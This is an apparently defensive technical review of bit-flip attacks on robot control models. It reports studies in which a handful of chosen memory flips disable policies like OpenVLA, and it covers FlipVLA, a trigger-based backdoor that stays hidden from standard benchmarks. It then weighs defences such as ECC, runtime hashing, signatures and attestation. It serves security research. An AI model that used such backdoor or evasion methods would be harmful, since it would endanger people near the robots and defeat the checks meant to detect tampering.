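Poisoned updates corrupt a controller's weights through its learning rule, but an attacker can also corrupt a policy that doesn't learn during operation by changing the memory that holds its weights. The smallest such change is a bit flip, which alters one stored binary digit. Radiation, ageing chips and low supply voltage cause accidental bit flips. On some memory chips, a hostile program can also use an effect called Rowhammer to flip bits in data it has no permission to write. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that accidental and deliberate faults can lead to the same unsafe movement. The robot's sensor readings stay genuine, so checking its observations doesn't reveal the fault.

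### What one flip does to a weight

To fit a large policy into a robot's computer, developers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer (INT8) from −128 to 127, with one scale factor for each row of weights. The software multiplies the integer by the scale to recover the weight, so at a scale of 0.001, a stored 5 means 0.005. In binary, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the leftmost bit, which counts for −128, changes the weight more than flipping any other bit. It gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight changes from 0.005 to −0.123.

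| Value of the flipped bit | New stored number | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 64 | 69 | 0.069 |
| −128 | −123 | −0.123 |

Developers choose the scale so that the largest weight in the row becomes 127 or −127. In this example, no weight in the row was larger than 0.127, so one flip turned one of the smallest weights into nearly the largest. The row's output then shifts by −0.128 times the input that weight multiplies. The flip has almost no effect if that input is usually close to zero, but it can be ruinous if the input is large at every step, because the error then recurs at every step.

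Bit flips can do far more damage to 16-bit floating-point weights than to INT8 weights, because floating-point weights have a separate exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.005 turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{36}$, whereas a flip can't change an INT8 weight by more than 128 times its scale. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten or more random flips in a 16-bit VLA made it produce invalid numbers. The paper concentrates on INT8, where random flips rarely do damage and a successful attack is therefore more informative.

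### A few chosen flips against hundreds of random ones

Gao and colleagues describe their study as the first bit-flip attack on a VLA. Their attacker knows the weights and uses a few recorded observations to estimate which flips would shift the robot's actions most. The attacker changes at most one bit in each chosen weight and does not alter the inputs or the training. Gao and colleagues assume that the robot's memory has no effective error correction and that an untrusted program may share it. They made the changes in software, so they measured how a set of flips affects a robot but did not test whether an attacker could cause those flips in a real memory chip.

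The tests covered a token model (OpenVLA), a direct-regression model (OpenVLA-OFT) and two flow-matching models (π0 and its successor π0.5). The table gives the success rate for each condition, measured over 24 to 50 simulated runs. SimplerEnv is another simulated benchmark, with a different robot.

| Model and tasks | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 88.0% | 0% with 3 | 80.0% with 300 |
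| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 80.0% | 0% with 5 | not reported |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 83.3% | 0% with 2 | not reported |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 50.0% | 0% with 1 | not reported |
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv "move near" | 58.3% | 0% with 10 | 41.7% with 300 |
| π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0% | 0% with about 100 | about 70% with 300 |
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 86.7% | 3.3% with 100 | 70.0% with 100 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 93.3% | 30.0% with 100, 0% with 300 | 96.7% with 300 |

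OpenVLA-OFT also failed after a single flip in its action head, the small final part that outputs the movements. On LIBERO, one to five chosen flips made the token and direct models fail, while the flow models needed about 100 to 300. Random flips had little effect. OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial averaged 90.0% over five random draws of 300 flips, and the drops in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. The models are vulnerable to changes in a few weights, which accidental flips are very unlikely to hit.

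Three flips shifted OpenVLA's individual movements by 0.105 on average, about 60% of the model's typical movement of 0.169 on the same scale. Gao and colleagues call this effect modest and attribute the total failure to errors that build up over roughly 200 steps. Feedback probably did make the errors worse, as the failure after one flip on the long tasks suggests, but the individual errors weren't small.

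In recorded scenes, three flips chosen to target the gripper reversed OpenVLA's gripper command on 99% of steps and hardly changed the arm's motion (a deviation of about 0.003). An arm in that state would reach for the cup normally but open its hand when it should close it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this attack in a closed loop.

Reducing the weights to four bits did not greatly change how many bit flips it took to make the models fail. OpenVLA then failed after two flips, and π0 still needed about 100 in a four-bit version that kept its normal performance.

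Physical experiments have produced few bit flips so far. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of discrete NVIDIA graphics cards, and Gao and colleagues report that it produced eight flips across four memory banks. Eight flips would be enough for the attacks on OpenVLA, but the attacker can't freely choose which bits flip, and the right ones may be out of reach on a given machine. Gao and colleagues don't claim that anyone could deliver 100 to 300 chosen flips.

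### Why flow models withstand more flips

One possible reason is that flow matching reaches an action in several steps, and later steps may shrink an error made earlier. Gao and colleagues derive a lower limit on the number of flips $K$ for this case:

$$K \ \ge\ \frac{D}{L\,b\,C(\mu)}, \qquad C(\mu) = \frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

$D$ is the action error the attacker wants, $b$ is the largest change that one flip makes to a weight, and $L$ is the most that a change in a weight can alter the network's output. The rate $\mu$ describes how strongly the steps pull different paths together, and $C$ is 1 if they don't.

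Gao and colleagues also measured how much of a change in the starting noise survives to the final action, and found 16% to 38% in π0 and 4% to 22% in π0.5. If these figures equal $e^{-\mu}$, then $C$ lies between about 0.3 and 0.64, and the attacker needs 1.6 to 3.4 times as many flips. The observed difference is closer to thirtyfold, so shrinking errors would explain only a small part of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement doesn't establish that the formula's condition holds. The flow models also differ from OpenVLA in other ways, including a separate network for actions and about half as many weights.

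The number of flips needed also depends on the quality of the attack. A less suitable version of the attack on π0 needed about 1,000 flips to do what the final version did with 100. Since 100 is only the result of the best attack so far, a defender shouldn't treat it as a margin of safety.

### The trial on a real arm

Gao and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy trained for real robots on a six-jointed arm that had to place a block in a bowl. A collaborator emulated the result of an attack by replacing 100 weights with the values that INT8 bit flips would have produced, without causing a memory fault. Each condition had 20 runs.

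| Weights | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 chosen changes | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 100 random changes | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |

The difference between the chosen changes and either control is far too large to be chance. But the random control is less strict than it looks, because its changes were spread over the whole network and all eight bit positions. Of the chosen changes, 99 were in the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into movements, and 96 were flips of the leftmost bit. A control with random leftmost-bit flips in the output layer would have shown how much damage comes from the choice of weights and how much from the layer alone. The trial also covers only one task, the one for which the attacker chose the changes.

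### Guarding a few layers

Since the damaging flips cluster in a few layers, a defender might protect only those layers. Gao and colleagues tested this by barring the attacker from changing the protected weights and then computing a new attack on the rest, so the attack was adaptive rather than a replay of the old flips. They didn't build a protection mechanism, so the test assumes that the protection is perfect.

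The first test ran OpenVLA-OFT on recorded scenes and counted the flips needed to move its actions by more than 0.5, about 60% of their normal size.

| Guarded part | Share of weights | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3 |
| Action head | 2.3% | 3 |
| Action head and one early language-model layer | 5.3% | 100 |
| First six language-model layers | 20.6% | 100 |

Guarding the action head alone did not help, although a single flip there had been enough to ruin the task. The attacker moved to an early layer of the language model and needed no more flips than before. Guarding that layer as well raised the number of flips needed from 3 to 100.

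In closed-loop simulation, the intact policy succeeded in 90% of runs, and 3 flips reduced this to zero when no weights were protected. Guarding only the early layer (3.1% of the weights) kept success at 80% with 3 flips, 83% with 10 and 60% with 100. Guarding a random 3.0% of the weights left success at 10%, so which weights are guarded matters as well as how many. The 60% figure is based on 18 successes in 30 runs (95% confidence interval 41% to 77%).

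The two experiments seem to use different models. The 90% baseline matches the token model, and Gao and colleagues report no closed-loop test of protection for OpenVLA-OFT, the model that failed after one flip in its action head. Guarding only the early layer of OpenVLA-OFT would leave that head exposed, so the 5.3% version is the safer choice for that model.

The method didn't carry over to π0. Gao and colleagues guarded 14% of its action network, but the attacker succeeded by corrupting other weights. A defender would need to guard a much larger share of such a model.

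The stronger argument for protecting only selected weights is speed, because the memory saving is small. A common arrangement keeps one check byte for every eight bytes of data. A model with 7 billion INT8 weights takes up 7 gigabytes, so protecting all of them needs $7/8 \approx 0.9$ gigabytes of check bytes. Protecting 5.3% of the weights needs $0.053 \times 7/8 \approx 0.05$ gigabytes, and protecting 3.1% needs about 0.03. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, either option saves less than 3% of the total, which is a small benefit for leaving about 95% of the weights open to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If the robot's computer can read and check 20 gigabytes per second, checking the whole model takes 0.35 seconds, and checking only the protected 5.3% takes about 0.02.

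### FlipVLA and the hidden trigger

Gao and colleagues also tried to make a VLA fail only when a checkerboard pattern was in view, but 10 to 30 flips ruined the policy on ordinary scenes as well. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) achieved selective failure with 68 flips, using a red mug unrelated to the task as the trigger. This creates a backdoor without retraining the model or accessing its training data.

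Part of the VLA already encodes which objects are in view. Sixty of the flips make one internal signal strong when the red mug is in view and near zero otherwise. The other eight, all in a single weight, amplify that signal so that it disturbs the robot's actions. Without the mug, there is almost no signal to amplify, so the policy behaves as before.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, a flow-matching VLA from NVIDIA, on the four LIBERO suites. They built a separate set of flips for each model and suite. The table shows success rates before and after the flips.

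| Model and suite | No added object | Red mug in view | Other added objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.6% → 98.0% | 97.2% → 9.9% | 97.9% → 92.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 96.2% → 96.0% | 90.0% → 1.0% | 90.0% → 89.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 99.5% → 98.5% | 96.6% → 0% | 97.8% → 97.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 95.0% → 94.5% | 75.5% → 2.0% | 77.0% → 71.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 96.5% → 97.0% | 95.0% → 7.5% | 97.0% → 96.3% |
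| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 98.0% → 96.5% | 88.5% → 5.0% | 90.8% → 92.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 98.5% → 99.0% | 97.0% → 0% | 98.5% → 97.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 90.0% → 91.0% | 77.5% → 5.5% | 82.8% → 79.8% |

A developer who re-ran the standard benchmark on the altered model would get results like those in the left-hand column, which show no change beyond normal variation. More runs wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of the benchmark's scenes contains the mug. The tester would have to put the right object in front of the camera without knowing what it is. The backdoor was also quite specific to the red mug. Success stayed at 65% to 99% with mugs of other colours, lowest with orange, and at 81% to 100% with other red objects. A blue mug beside a red box didn't set off the backdoor either. In further tests on GR00T, a blue tetrahedron and a green cube also worked as triggers.

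Tests with unfamiliar objects give a faint warning of corrupted weights. OpenVLA-OFT's success with other added objects fell by about five points on the Spatial suite, but hardly at all on several of the other suites. Zhao and colleagues ran 13,680 such trials, enough to measure the Spatial drop, but a tester running 200 could easily miss it.

Selective protection of the kind Gao and colleagues propose would not have covered the altered layers. In OpenVLA-OFT, all 68 flips are in the projector, a small block that translates image features into the form the language model expects. In GR00T, they are in the block that connects the vision-language model to the action network. Gao and colleagues searched only the language model's layers and the action head, so their ranking could not have included the projector. Protecting only the layers that one attack favours leaves a model exposed to an attack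 with a different aim.

Adding the two affected projector layers to the guarded set would add little overhead, since they have about 52 million weights, less than 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Covering either one might be enough to stop this backdoor, though Zhao and colleagues tested no defence. On GR00T, they applied the two groups of flips separately. With the mug in view, the model completed 380 of 400 runs with only the first group and 379 with only the second, compared with 380 for the original. However, an attacker who knew these layers were guarded would target others, and blocks with the same structure are common in modern networks.

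Their study is further from a practical attack than its success rates suggest. It took place in simulation, and the researchers flipped the bits in software. Both models stored their weights in a 16-bit format, in which one flip can change a number enormously, and the study does not establish whether the method works with INT8 weights. The format also explains why 68 random flips, used as a control, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to zero in every scene. If each flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's 16 bits, the chance that at least one hits the top exponent bit is $1-(15/16)^{68} \approx 99\%$. Accidental faults therefore matter much more to a robot with 16-bit weights than to one with INT8 weights.

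### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data and repairs flipped bits when the computer reads the data. The usual code adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which is the overhead of one byte in eight used above. It corrects one flipped bit in each group of 64 and detects two. If three or more flip, it may miss the error or change a bit that was right.

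Each 64-bit group holds eight INT8 weights. ECC would correct the three flips that stopped OpenVLA unless at least two fell in the same group. It could not handle the eight FlipVLA flips that share a weight, because they all fall in one group. The other 60 FlipVLA flips are spread over a row of 8,704 weights, so ECC would probably correct many of them and weaken the trigger. Nobody has tested either attack against ECC.

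*GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rent out graphics cards with ECC switched off by default. It also reports that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6%. The default matters when a robot's policy runs on a rented machine that other customers' programs may share. If the robot has its own computer that runs only its maker's software, attackers would have to break into that computer before they could corrupt the weights.

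ECC also isn't a complete defence. Researchers defeated it on ordinary computer memory before anyone attacked graphics cards. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that ECC was enough to stop the four earlier attacks on graphics cards because they caused so few flips. GPUThor's own attack targets cards with ECC switched on, so a defender should no longer assume that ECC is enough.

A stronger code can correct more flips, but it normally needs more memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra memory by hiding the check bits in the model itself. It protects only the top few bits of the weights in sensitive layers, and writes the check bits into the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes do no visible harm. A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights share a group.

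In their setting for language models, each group covers the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code corrects up to 12 errors per group. If an attacker flips only the leftmost bit of each weight, a group contains at most 12 errors, so the code corrects every such attack on the guarded layers, however many flips it uses. An attacker has to flip at least two bits in the same weight to get past it. All 100 changes in the real-arm trial were single flips in the top two bits of different weights, so this code would have corrected every one in a guarded layer.

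Rahaman and colleagues tested several published attacks on language models. In one, ten flips cut an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71% to 27%, close to chance, and the code restored it to 71%. An attacker who knew the code and the grouping, but faced no secret key, needed about 600 flips on a smaller model to do the damage that 26 had done without the code. With the key in use, up to 1,300 flips did no harm.

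The scheme can protect at most about 48% of a model before it runs out of space for the check bits, so its users still have to choose which layers to guard. On one image classifier with 10% coverage, the code repaired every error in the guarded layers, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of bit flips in the other layers. A similar failure seems likely for π0, where the attack moved to unguarded weights. Rahaman and colleagues did not test a robot policy, and they assume that errors fall only in the guarded layers and leave the hidden check bits intact.

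### Checking the weights while the robot runs

A checksum is a short number calculated from the weights, which the robot can recalculate later and compare with a stored copy. The simplest checksum is a sum. Suppose four stored weights are 5, 20, −7 and 40, which add up to 58. If the leftmost bit of the first weight flips, the 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −70, so the check detects the change. But if the leftmost bit of −7 also flips, that weight becomes 121 and the sum is 58 again. An attacker who knows the method can exploit this, so a defender needs a cryptographic hash, for which no one can find two inputs that give the same result. A hash of the whole model takes 32 bytes, compared with 0.9 gigabytes of check data for ECC, but it can only detect a change, not repair it.

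*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides defences for deployed weights into those that make a model more tolerant of faults and those that check it against a stored signature. A signature check doesn't require predicting which flips are dangerous. If it covered every weight, it would catch both the attack on OpenVLA and all 68 FlipVLA flips, whether or not a mug was in view. It would also raise an alarm at every legitimate change, so a robot that adjusts its network weights during operation needs a new signature after each approved update.

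How useful a check is depends on when it runs, because a two-second attack can be enough to ruin a task, as with the patches. A hash computed at start-up cannot detect a bit flip that happens an hour later, and a hash computed once a minute may detect it too late for the task in progress.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster check for language models. It feeds the model a fixed test input and checks that the numbers in the last layer exactly match stored ones, so it can detect corruption even when the model's answer looks sensible. With a test input of 200 words or word pieces, it detected between 91% and 99.8% of single random bit flips across ten models, and slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits, where they did no measurable harm. It caught all the published attacks tested, which used 5 to 25 flips.

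For a VLA, the test input would have to include camera images, because text-only input never passes through the projector and the check would miss the FlipVLA changes. With an image, the check would probably catch them even without a mug in the picture, because the altered channel no longer produces its original numbers. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and no one has tested it. Tahmasivand and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows the test input and searches for flips that leave its result unchanged. A secret or frequently changed input would make that harder.

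Stopping the robot after an alarm is safe for an arm above an empty table, but less safe for a legged robot in mid-stride or an arm with a needle in tissue. It also lets an attacker who only wants to stop the robot succeed. Tahmasivand and colleagues therefore store extra data, equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, from which the software can recalculate up to 50 damaged weights per layer. They report that this is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. Automatic repair can go wrong if the damage exceeds what the error-correcting code can handle. Rahaman and colleagues found that a hardware checker that corrected errors on the fly restored wrong values, without warning, in 44% to 47% of blocks with that much damage. Their preferred design only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software.

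### Signed weights and trusted hardware

A developer can sign a model by calculating its hash and encrypting the hash with a private key. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key before it loads the weights. This detects a file that someone altered on a server or during an update. It doesn't detect a bit flip in memory after loading, unless the robot keeps hashing the copy in memory.

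Trusted hardware protects the check itself. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that runs code in isolation, so that even the operating system can't read or change it. It also hashes what it has loaded. In remote attestation, the hardware signs this hash and sends it to another computer, which compares it with the approved value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that a match is evidence that the system started with the approved software on genuine hardware. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, on whether the list of approved values is up to date, and on whether the manufacturer can be trusted.

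A measurement at start-up has the same gap as a signature. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that attestation has to cover what a system does while it runs, and also cites a later method for machines that control physical processes. Isolation alone doesn't close the gap. It stops other programs from writing to the protected memory, but a Rowhammer flip happens inside the memory chip without any such write, so the hardware also has to check the memory's contents.

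A check on the original weights can also miss an attack that adds a second network. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) left a simulated wheeled robot's controller unchanged and added a much smaller network beside it. The small network multiplies the wheel speeds by a number that is normally 1. When the robot enters a 20 by 20 centimetre area near its charging station, the number changes, and the robot either stops short of the charger or speeds up dangerously. The original weights still match their hash, so to catch this attack the signature or measurement has to cover the whole software package, including the code that connects the networks.

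The table compares the four measures against these kinds of tampering.

| Measure | Flip in memory during operation | Weights file altered before loading | Extra network added beside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | repairs one flip per 64 bits; several may get through | no protection | no protection |
| Repeated hash of the weights in memory | detects it at the next check | detects it, if the reference value is genuine | no protection |
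| Signature checked at loading | no protection | detects it | detects it only if the signature covers all the software |
| Attestation at start-up | no protection | detects it, if the measurement includes the weights | detects it only if the measurement covers all the software |

Younesi and colleagues assume an attacker inside the developer's supply chain or update system, who may corrupt the weights before the developer signs them. The signature is then valid and the attestation succeeds. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. The measured value is useful only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. A neural network's weights are harder to audit than code, because a reader can't see a trigger in a list of numbers. The developer therefore needs a trustworthy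 record of the weights as they came out of training, and has to take the hash at that point.
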